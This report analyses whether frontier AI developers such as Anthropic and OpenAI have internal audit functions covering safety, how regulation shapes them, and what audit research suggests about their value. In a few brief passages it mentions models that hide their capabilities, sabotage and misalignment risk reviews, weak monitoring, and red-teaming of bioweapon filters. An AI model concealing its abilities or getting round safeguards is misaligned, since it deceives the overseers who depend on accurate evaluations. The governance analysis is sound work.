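A decision in November 2026 illustrates what auditors with a safety remit could do. One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI research that doubles the pace of AI progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic amended its prospectus on 10 November to state that it had met this threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain.

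Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. Under the policy, the company must get a full outside review of any Risk Report that covers a model past this threshold and has important passages removed. But it is unclear whether the next report needs that review if the company has met the threshold and none of its models has. Internal auditors could ask management for a written answer before the report is due, so that nobody settles the question under deadline pressure.

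In *Berkeley Law professor*, an opinion article about the share sale, Gadinis (2026) considers monitoring the weakest part of Anthropic's governance. He notes that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it does not monitor all uses of its models and may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Both risks, which management has already disclosed to investors, belong in an audit plan.

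### OpenAI

OpenAI was setting up an internal audit function in July 2026. *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader*, a job advertisement from that month, describes a new team building internal audit "from the ground up". The team is to provide independent assurance and advice, and to report to executives, regulators and the board. *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader* advertises a second post on the same team, covering areas such as accounting, payroll and regulatory compliance.

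The technology post comes closer to covering safety than either of Anthropic's posts. Its remit includes model governance, monitoring and human oversight, and the auditor would examine system logs and code repositories, which would be enough to test whether anyone had used a model before its sign-off. The advertisement mentions "responsible AI", but that could mean only checking a customer-service chatbot for bias. It does not mention the company's Preparedness Framework, dangerous-capability evaluations or catastrophic harm.

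The required experience also suggests that the role is meant for an ordinary technology auditor. Applicants need at least 12 years in fields such as cybersecurity or technology audit. They should know about the risks of machine learning but need not have built or run an evaluation of a frontier model. Someone with this background would need a specialist's help to judge the evaluations.

OpenAI's careers page lists both internal audit posts under Finance. This may be only an administrative label, but WorldCom's auditors were also in the finance chief's department, which discouraged staff from confiding in them. OpenAI's directors should ensure that the finance chief does not control the auditors' budget or pay. The technology post pays $342,000 to $380,000 plus shares, which would give the auditor a personal stake in releases going ahead on time.

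These new auditors are unlikely to have completed a safety engagement by early December. Two auditors who started on 1 September and spent four and a half months on their first engagement would finish in mid-January. Existing staff could have started sooner, but a team still hiring its leaders in July probably had other work to do first.

### Developers inside larger companies, and in China

In 2024, Schuett found no frontier developer that seemed to have an internal audit function. The words "from the ground up" suggest that he was right about OpenAI. Whether he was right about Google DeepMind depends on whether its parent company counts, because Alphabet's audit committee already oversaw an internal audit function when he was writing. The audit committees of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft did too.

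An internal audit function at the parent company establishes only the first of the four claims. The committee's charter would be the same whether Alphabet's auditors tested every part of Google DeepMind's safety framework last year or never visited the laboratory.

Microsoft states in its Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, that the framework is subject to the company's normal corporate governance procedures, including independent internal audit and board oversight. This is better evidence that internal audit covers safety than anything in the advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it does not establish that an audit has taken place.

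xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which filed a prospectus in June 2026. Selling shares to the public brings SpaceX under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so it needs people who can test its financial controls. Whether those people will ever examine Grok, xAI's model, is a separate matter.

Among Chinese developers, Alibaba and Tencent are large listed companies whose annual reports describe internal audit departments. Zhipu and MiniMax, which specialise in AI, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and became subject to the stock exchange's rules on internal audit. DeepSeek is privately held and is not subject to such rules.

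In the table, "open" means that the evidence described here does not settle the claim either way.

| Developer | Has the function | Remit covers AI safety | Completed safety engagements | Findings changed something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes (April 2026) | Open; not mentioned in two advertisements or in the policy's governance section (July 2026) | Open; a self-review in October 2024 does not count | Open; the self-review changed the policy |
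| OpenAI | Yes, but new (July 2026) | Partly: model governance and human oversight (July 2026) | Open, but unlikely so far | Open |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, at Alphabet (before 2024) | Open | Open | Open |
| Microsoft | Yes (before 2024) | Yes, on paper (February 2025) | Open | Open |
| Amazon | Yes (before 2024) | Open | Open | Open |
| Meta | Yes (before 2024) | Open | Open | Open |
| xAI | Open at SpaceX | Open | Open | Open |
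| Alibaba and Tencent | Yes (before 2024) | Open | Open | Open |
| Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek | Open | Open | Open | Open |

### Teams that do similar work

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which probes the company's alignment strategies, is the easiest to mistake for internal audit of safety. In 2025 the team reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Anthropic published that review alongside METR's. A board could learn a lot from such a review.

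The team still lacks several features of an internal audit function. Its mandate covers alignment, so it has no general duty to examine weight security, incident response or what executives tell the board. It would also need a charter that made it independent of management. Anthropic could broaden the mandate and grant such a charter, but the team would then have to stop advising on any alignment work that it later audited. That might do more harm than good if the team makes the models safer mainly through its advice.

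Other teams and reviews have different gaps:

| Team or review | What it does | Why it is not internal audit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Frontier Red Team | Examines, before each release, whether a model could help cyberattackers | Its results feed into management's release decision |
| Anthropic's automated red-teaming | Looks for ways past the company's bioweapon filters | It tests one safeguard, and the company set the goal and decided that it had met it |
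| Anthropic's security compliance staff | Arrange security certifications with outside assessors | They help the company to pass the assessments |
| OpenAI's Internal Controls function | Designs controls over financial reporting | It belongs to management and does not cover model safety |
| METR's October 2026 review of part of Anthropic's Risk Report | Assesses the company's argument about misaligned models | METR is an outside organisation and worked only from the report |

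The automated red-teaming is useful work that an auditor could make more credible. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company set a goal of finding at least as many serious weaknesses as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting them. The company compared its system with the bounties it ran between 20 April and 11 September 2026, and declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. Internal auditors could check that the comparison included every weakness the outsiders reported, and that the people who rated each weakness did not know who had found it.

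METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although Anthropic removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. Management should have no such power over an internal audit report to the board.

OpenAI's *Manager, Revenue Risk & Compliance (FRM)* is a post in a team called Internal Controls. Despite its name, the team is something internal auditors would examine rather than an internal audit team, because it designs controls and is part of the finance department's risk management group.

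### What pushes developers to adopt it

The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function that gives management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of risk management and internal control. Newly listed companies have a year to set one up. Companies can hire an outside firm for the work, but not the firm that audits their accounts. Nasdaq has no such requirement. It proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it after companies objected, largely because of the cost.

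Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are listed on Nasdaq, and Anthropic applied in October 2026 to list there. Nasdaq does not require an internal audit function, so its rules do not explain why these companies have internal auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a more likely reason. It does not require an internal audit function either, but companies must have their financial controls tested every year, and internal auditors are an obvious choice to do it. This also helps explain why Anthropic's job advertisements focus so heavily on finance.

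Hong Kong's exchange expects listed companies to have an internal audit function or explain why they do not. Alibaba's shares also trade in New York, but the New York exchange lets foreign companies follow their home country's practice on internal audit.

The rules for AI developers address safety but cover auditors in less detail. Commitment 8 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring internal audit of safety. It requires assurance to the board, which Gomez and colleagues think internal audit could provide. The code gives a chief audit executive and a head of internal audit as examples of who could be responsible for this, with support from an internal audit function "or equivalent". A signatory could also give the job to a committee, so it can comply without hiring an internal auditor for safety.

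Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains Commitment 8. Meta refused to sign, and none of the leading Chinese developers was among the first signatories. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a framework that describes how they divide up these responsibilities, but they do not have to publish all of it. The AI Office may therefore know much more than the public about who provides this assurance.

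California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, the internal governance practices they use to ensure that they follow it. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow the framework, which gives them a reason to have auditors check those statements first. But the act lets developers choose their governance practices, so a developer could use a compliance team that reports to the head of research instead of auditors.

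The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to name senior staff responsible for compliance. Compliance is a management task, so naming these staff would not give the board an independent check. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

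| Rule | Requires an internal audit function? | Is it about AI safety? |
|---|---|---|
| New York Stock Exchange | Yes | No |
| Nasdaq | No | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 404 | No, but someone must test financial controls | No |
| Hong Kong exchange | Yes, or an explanation | No |
| EU code, Commitment 8 | No, but it is one way to comply | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Yes |

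A developer can therefore comply with every rule in the table even if its auditors examine only the accounts and its safety team reports only to management. A board that wants its auditors to examine safety will have to add safety to their charter.

### Expert opinion and outside ratings

Experts supported internal audit before developers began hiring for it. In 2023, Schuett and several co-authors asked 92 specialists from AI developers, universities and civil society about 50 possible practices for developers, and 51 of the 92 replied. On average, respondents agreed with each practice, including an internal audit function that is independent of senior management and reports to the board. Schuett later noted that this was the only earlier study to mention internal audit at AI developers.

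The survey is weak evidence that internal audit should come before other measures, because respondents did not have to choose between, for example, an audit team and more staff for evaluations. Nearly half of the people invited did not reply, and those who did may have favored safety measures more than the rest.

SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates developers' risk management, includes a criterion for whether a company's internal audit function is involved in AI governance. This is more useful than checking whether the function exists, because it would distinguish companies whose auditors examine safety from those whose auditors examine only the accounts. But SaferAI bases its ratings on what companies publish, so a low mark can mean either that no auditor has looked at safety or that the company has not mentioned it. Developers could remove much of this doubt without revealing secrets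 by publishing the audit charter and a yearly list of the safety subjects their auditors have examined.

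## Would internal audit make frontier AI development safer?

No frontier developer is known to have completed an internal audit of its safety work, so nobody can yet measure what such audits achieve. The case for them rests on an argument, with some support from research on other companies. Schuett does not set out his argument step by step, but it needs all of these premises:

1. Developers' risk management has serious flaws that someone inside the company could find.
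2. Internal auditors would find some flaws that everyone else misses.
3. The board would learn about them.
4. The board or management would fix them in time.
5. The benefit would exceed the cost in delay, staff and false confidence.

Schuett starts from five problems in governing frontier AI. They support different parts of the argument, and one of them also counts against it.

| Problem | Why it arises | What it means for the argument |
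|---|---|---|
| Unexpected capabilities | Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, and nobody can test for all of them | Developers have probably missed some |
| Deployment safety | Users can get around safeguards, or remove them by training the model further | Finding a flaw before release is worth more than finding it afterwards |
| Proliferation | Thieves can copy a model, rivals can reproduce it, and nobody can recall published weights | Some mistakes are permanent, which raises the value of preventing them |
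| Risk assessment | There is little history to learn from, and methods are cruder than in nuclear power or aviation | Assessments are likely to be flawed, but auditors also lack a good standard to judge them by |
| Risk governance | In 2024, developers did not seem to have board risk committees, chief risk officers or internal auditors | Boards might not hear about flaws, though Anthropic and OpenAI have since filled some of these gaps |

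### Would auditors find flaws that others miss?

Developers' risk management has flaws that an insider could find. Anthropic's review of its own evaluations in 2024 found that some lacked basic techniques, and in 2026 the company learned of a gap that had existed in its bioweapon filters for eleven months.

Internal auditors are well suited to finding ordinary flaws, such as a gap in a filter, and a flaw like that could start a catastrophe. But the worst flaw might be harder to find. It might be a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test for, or a model that hides what it can do, and auditors have no better way of finding these than researchers do. This is a good reason not to expect internal audit to make AI safe by itself.

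Schuett also suggests less ordinary work for auditors. They could examine how the company chooses its evaluations and ask industry bodies what other developers test. If three rivals test whether their models can manipulate people and this developer does not, the auditors can report the gap without designing a test themselves. They could also use early evaluation results to predict later ones. If their predictions were often wrong, executives would have reason to trust the early results less.

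Others might have found the same flaws without an internal audit. Suppose a developer's internal auditors find four serious flaws, and its evaluation team and METR would have found three of them within a month. The auditors have then found one additional flaw and caught the other three up to a month sooner. Auditors are likely to contribute more where few others look, such as at the use of unreleased models inside the company.

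Some flaws are already known. Schuett cites a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, which suggests that frontier developers could not defend themselves against the most advanced cyberattackers. A board that has read this report does not need an auditor to discover the problem, and fixing it would take money, engineers and a willingness to slow down.

### Would the board hear about the flaws and act?

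Schuett gives the example of directors who believe that their company's safety framework is effective, without knowing that the company has not implemented parts of it. An auditor could correct that belief with a one-page report. But senior managers can capture auditors, and auditors sometimes soften bad news for the audit committee. Directors who receive too many separate safety reports may also read none of them properly. Schuett cites research on "assurance fatigue", which can set in when several groups check a company without coordinating.

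Directors who do hear about a flaw may still accept it, because they can see what a delay costs but not a catastrophe that it prevented. The board can make this less likely by deciding before testing starts which findings would stop a launch. It would then have to break its own rule to launch anyway. Boards and executives do change such rules, as JPMorgan's did when they raised a risk limit that traders had just exceeded, but they have to do so openly.

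An audit prevents harm only if every step from finding a flaw to fixing it succeeds. Suppose auditors find 40% of the serious flaws that everyone else has missed, 80% of those are reported clearly to the board, and the board gets 60% of those fixed in time. The company would then fix about 19% of the missed flaws (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.6). If the board got only 20% of the reported flaws fixed in time, the figure would be about 6%.

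These numbers are guesses, useful mainly for showing how quickly the benefit shrinks. Fixing 19% of the remaining flaws would still be valuable if some of them could kill people.

### What research on other companies has found

Researchers have tested the whole chain in other industries by comparing companies with better and worse internal auditors. Of the outcomes they studied, serious misconduct by executives is probably the closest to a safety failure. In *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, Ege (2013) studied 617 companies between 2000 and 2009. He scored their internal auditors from zero to six, with points for things like experience, professional certificates, budget and reporting to the audit committee. He then looked for credible allegations of fraud, bribery or other deliberate wrongdoing.

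Companies with better internal auditors had less misconduct. In his executive summary, Ege reports that a company whose auditors scored one standard deviation above average was 2.3 percentage points less likely to have misconduct in a given year, a reduction of about a quarter from the average rate of 9.9%. He controlled for differences in the companies' boards, audit committees and external auditors.

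The auditors' competence explained this result, and their objectivity made no measurable difference. Ege also found no sign that competence and objectivity reinforce each other, although Abbott and colleagues did in their research on company accounts. One likely reason is that 87% of the internal audit functions in Ege's sample already reported to the audit committee, so he had few others to compare them with. His result therefore supports hiring skilled auditors but gives little support for letting them report to the chief executive.

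Ege could count only misconduct that came to light. The companies he studied had also volunteered for an IIA survey, and more than half took part only once. However, they had more accounting misconduct than similar companies that had not taken part, so the volunteers were not obviously better behaved.

The evidence on company accounts is more mixed. *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management* (Prawitt, Smith and Wood, 2009), which also used a six-part score, found that companies with better internal auditors manipulated their profits less, judging by abnormal accruals and how often the companies just met or barely beat analysts' forecasts.

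According to Ege, however, better auditors were associated with smaller accrual adjustments only when those adjustments lowered profit. Executives sometimes lower profit on purpose in a bad year so that later years look better. A board that worries about executives exaggerating a model's safety should care more about adjustments that raise profit, where Prawitt and colleagues found no effect.

Researchers have since studied similar questions in other countries and for other outcomes. Ismael and Kamel (2021), in *Internal audit quality and earnings management*, used questionnaires from 115 heads of internal audit at British listed companies. *The Real Effects of Internal Audit Function Quality* (2022) reports a link between the quality of internal audit and how efficiently companies invest. *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality*, which covers Malaysian companies,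 initially found that better internal audit accompanied more abnormal accruals, the opposite of the expected relationship.

A 2011 study by Lin and colleagues linked good internal audit to better controls over financial reporting. It examined the control weaknesses that companies disclosed, but the number of disclosed weaknesses is hard to interpret. A company that discloses more weaknesses than another may have worse controls, or its auditors may look harder. The number of safety problems reported by an AI developer's auditors would be hard to interpret for the same reason.

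*Are Internal Audits Associated with Reductions in Perceived Risk?* (Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues, 2020) matched business units that had been audited with units of the same company that had not. The heads of the audited units reported a larger fall in risk and a larger improvement in performance. This is the most useful design for an AI developer to copy. Its main weakness is that the managers rated their own units, and a manager who has just been through an audit and fixed the problems it found will naturally feel safer.

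The largest effect concerns profit. Jiang, Messier and Wood, in *The Association between Internal Audit Operations-Related Services and Firm Operating Performance*, matched a 2010 survey of heads of internal audit with the accounts of 268 listed companies. Companies whose internal auditors did more than the median amount of work on operations, such as finding waste or advising on strategy, earned a return on their operating assets about 4.5 percentage points higher than the rest.

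The median return was only 4.6%, so the effect is suspiciously large. The measure also included whether the head of internal audit strongly agreed that the function added value, which is easier to believe at a profitable company. The result held when Jiang and colleagues left out any single part of the measure, so this cannot be the whole explanation. But they found the effect only at companies that compete by cutting costs, not at those that compete through new products, which frontier AI developers resemble much more.

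### Careful companies and rare catastrophes

Better-run companies may simply choose better auditors. Suppose 1,000 companies have honest executives and 1,000 have dishonest ones. Misconduct occurs at 4% of the honest companies and 16% of the dishonest ones, and the auditors have no effect on it. But 800 of the honest companies hire good auditors, compared with 200 of the dishonest ones.

| | Honest companies with misconduct | Dishonest companies with misconduct | Overall rate |
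|---|---|---|---|
| Good auditors | 32 of 800 | 32 of 200 | 6.4% |
| Poor auditors | 8 of 200 | 128 of 800 | 13.6% |

Companies with good auditors would have less than half as much misconduct as other companies, even though the auditors had prevented none of it. Researchers can control for the number of independent directors and other things they can measure, but not directly for honesty.

Ege tried to address this by looking at what companies did after their misconduct came out. They hired more experienced and better certified internal auditors than similar companies did. This suggests that their boards thought good auditors would help, but boards can be wrong, and some companies have little choice. Ege mentions the drug company Amgen, which agreed with a government inspector to set up an internal audit programme after illegally marketing two drugs.

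Comparing units of the same company removes differences between companies, but not between units. Auditors tend to visit a unit when its risk looks unusually high, and unusually high risk often falls even without an audit. Careful matching reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

The research also concerns fraud, which is a different kind of failure from overlooking a fault in an AI evaluation. Executives who commit fraud know what they are doing, so the fear of an audit may stop them. It won't deter a researcher who is unaware of a fault, so auditors can help only by finding it.

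Researchers also couldn't repeat these studies with AI catastrophes as the outcome. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and internal audit halves it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 4,700 years of experience from developers with internal audit and as many from developers without it. With five developers in each group, that would take more than 900 years.

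Researchers would have to study smaller failures, such as missed sign-offs or filters that are not running. A developer could help by randomly choosing which of several equally risky units its auditors visit first. Outside testers could then look for failures in all of them six months later. A single developer has too few units for a precise answer, but random selection would at least keep auditors from picking the units most likely to improve.

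### Delay and competition

Schuett accepts that internal audit would slow developers down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods. Repeating the work could have taken further weeks or months.

He argues that such a delay might benefit the developer itself. When Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value. This is a weak argument for auditing safety, because investors were reacting to a mistake everyone could see, and a company can release a model with a badly tested bioweapon safeguard without suffering any embarrassment.

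Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. A rapid review of six to eight weeks would take up 38% to 51% of that time. Few developers would agree to delay every launch for a review. But auditors can do most of their work between launches, so a launch has to wait only if they find something serious.

A delay could also make the world less safe if it allowed a more careless rival to take the lead. But the same objection applies to every safety measure that takes time, including the evaluations themselves. Companies can also easily abuse it, because nearly all of them think their rivals are more careless. A two-week delay will seldom change which company leads. A developer that expects repeated delays of several months has a stronger case for the objection, although it should also investigate why its models keep failing.

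### Scarce experts

Perhaps people who could audit safety work should do safety work instead. Suppose a developer with 40 evaluation researchers moves two of them to a six-person audit team. The other four auditors come from IT security and corporate governance, so they would not have been building evaluations anyway. If the team does eight audits a year and each takes 300 hours of the remaining researchers' time, that is another 2,400 hours, or the working time of 1.6 people. In total, auditing would take the time of 3.6 researchers, or 9% of the evaluation staff.

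Using 9% of the staff to check the work of the other 91% seems reasonable. In a team of 40, the last two researchers would probably add more by finding out whether the existing tests work than by running a few more. At a developer with ten evaluation researchers, the same audits would occupy 36% of the staff, which is far too much. A company of that size should audit fewer subjects and borrow outside specialists.

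### False confidence

People may take less care if they think an auditor will catch their mistakes. Suppose a developer's own teams catch 70% of serious flaws before launch, and an audit then leads to the repair of 19% of the rest. About 24% of the flaws would remain, instead of 30%.

But suppose the teams catch only 60% of the flaws themselves because they know that auditors will check their work. After the audit, 32% of the flaws remain, and the company is less safe than it was without auditors. In this example, the audit has no benefit once the teams catch less than about 63% of the flaws themselves.

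Researchers may instead check their work more carefully if they expect an auditor to read it, which would give the audit value beyond its findings. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whom the company blames for a missed flaw. If the team that ran the evaluation still has to answer for it, that team has no excuse to relax because of an audit. The developer can also check whether teams are relaxing by recording how many flaws each one finds before the auditors arrive.

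### Audits that become a ritual

The accounting scholar Michael Power has argued that people may care more about whether an organisation has been audited than about whether the audit had any substance. Schuett raises this concern in a footnote and thinks it might also apply to internal audit.

It applies to his own suggestion that the first frontier developer to set up an internal audit function would get most of the good publicity. The company would get the same publicity for a weak function as for a strong one, and the weak one would be cheaper and less annoying. He also warns that staff might follow a safety framework only superficially. Auditors who check only whether the required steps were completed would then confirm that everything was in order.

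External audit firms show how staff can adapt to being checked. The firms inspect some of their own audits to see whether the work was good enough. Aobdia reports in *Audit Firm Internal Governance, Auditor Behavior, and Financial Reporting Quality* that the partners in charge can often predict when an inspection will come and which of their audits it will cover. Their teams then concentrate their effort on that audit.

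An evaluation team that knew the auditors would examine its biology tests in March could polish those tests and neglect the ones for hacking. The auditors can make this harder by examining work the team has already finished, and by waiting until they arrive to choose which tests to examine.

Power's concern is a reason to distrust a developer that merely announces an internal audit function, but it does not show that all such functions are ineffective. A board can check its own by asking which decisions changed because of an audit in the past two years. If the auditors have produced thirty reports and nobody can name a launch, test or safeguard that changed as a result, the company should reform the function or stop funding it.

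### A flawed evaluation found two weeks before launch

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on 15 June. The developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards if the model can solve at least 20 of 100 hacking tasks. The evaluation team reports that the model solved 15, and the responsible executive approves the launch.

On 1 June, an internal auditor compares the score sheet with the server's records. The test software crashed on 40 of the 100 tasks before the model could finish, and the program counted every crash as a failure. The model had solved 15 of the other 60, or 25%. Its correct score could be anywhere from 15 to 55, depending on how it does on the 40 tasks that crashed.

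The auditors do not have time for a rapid review, but this fault does not require one. The evaluation team repairs the software and reruns the 40 tasks in three days. The model solves 11 of them, which brings its score to 26. The stronger safeguards will take four weeks to build, so the launch would have to wait until early July.

| Step | What has to happen | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | An auditor compares the score with the original records | The auditor checks only that a score and a signature exist |
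| Adding something new | Nobody else would have noticed the crashes before launch | An outside evaluator had already reported them |
| Telling the board | The chief audit executive calls the chair of the audit committee at once | The finding waits for the next quarterly meeting, in July |
| Acting on it | The board postpones the launch | Management argues that the crashed tasks were unrepresentative, or raises the threshold to 30 |
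| Being worth the cost | The safeguards prevent more harm than the delay causes | The same fault affected other tests, and the board assumes that the auditors have checked them all |

The auditors can reduce the last of these dangers by telling the board exactly what they have checked. In a day or two, they could search the records of the other evaluations for crashes, but they could not tell by 15 June whether those evaluations were otherwise sound.

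The auditors could also have avoided much of the delay. If they had examined the test software in March, using the previous model's results, they would probably have found the same fault. The team could have repaired it before the new model existed, and the company would have known in May that it needed stronger safeguards. Much of the friction executives complain about comes from auditing too late.

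### Who can force a developer to act?

Whether the delay is worth its cost depends on who would pay for the damage. Suppose waiting costs the developer $60 million in lost sales. The safeguards would halve the chance that someone uses the model for a cyberattack causing $20 billion of damage, from 1% to 0.5%. On average, they would prevent $100 million of damage, so society gains from the delay. But if the developer would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the delay saves it only $10 million. A board that considers only the company's money would launch on 15 June, however good the audit was.

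A developer's board controls the internal auditors' budget and can ignore their findings or abolish the function. This is the best argument for the view that only regulators can bind a developer. Schuett largely agrees. He thinks society should not rely on developers to adopt internal audit voluntarily or let them "grade their own homework", and that regulation will eventually be necessary.

Outside auditors only partly solve the problem. They can embarrass a developer in public but, like internal auditors, cannot force it to act. They need a law that gives them access and requires the developer to respond.

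However, a regulator also has to know the facts. In the example, a rule requiring stronger safeguards at a score of 20 would have achieved nothing on 31 May, because everyone believed the score was 15. The rule would apply once the auditor discovered that the score was 26. California already requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so directors who launched the model after hearing about the higher score would risk breaking the law as well as their own policy.

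Governments could also require developers to have internal auditors, as they do for banks. Schuett notes that the law in other industries often states this requirement only as a general principle and leaves the details to guidance. A general principle would suit AI, because a detailed list of required audits would soon be out of date. But it would also let a reluctant developer hire two auditors, give them little access and claim to comply. A regulator could make that harder by asking to see the audit plan, the findings and evidence that the fixes worked.
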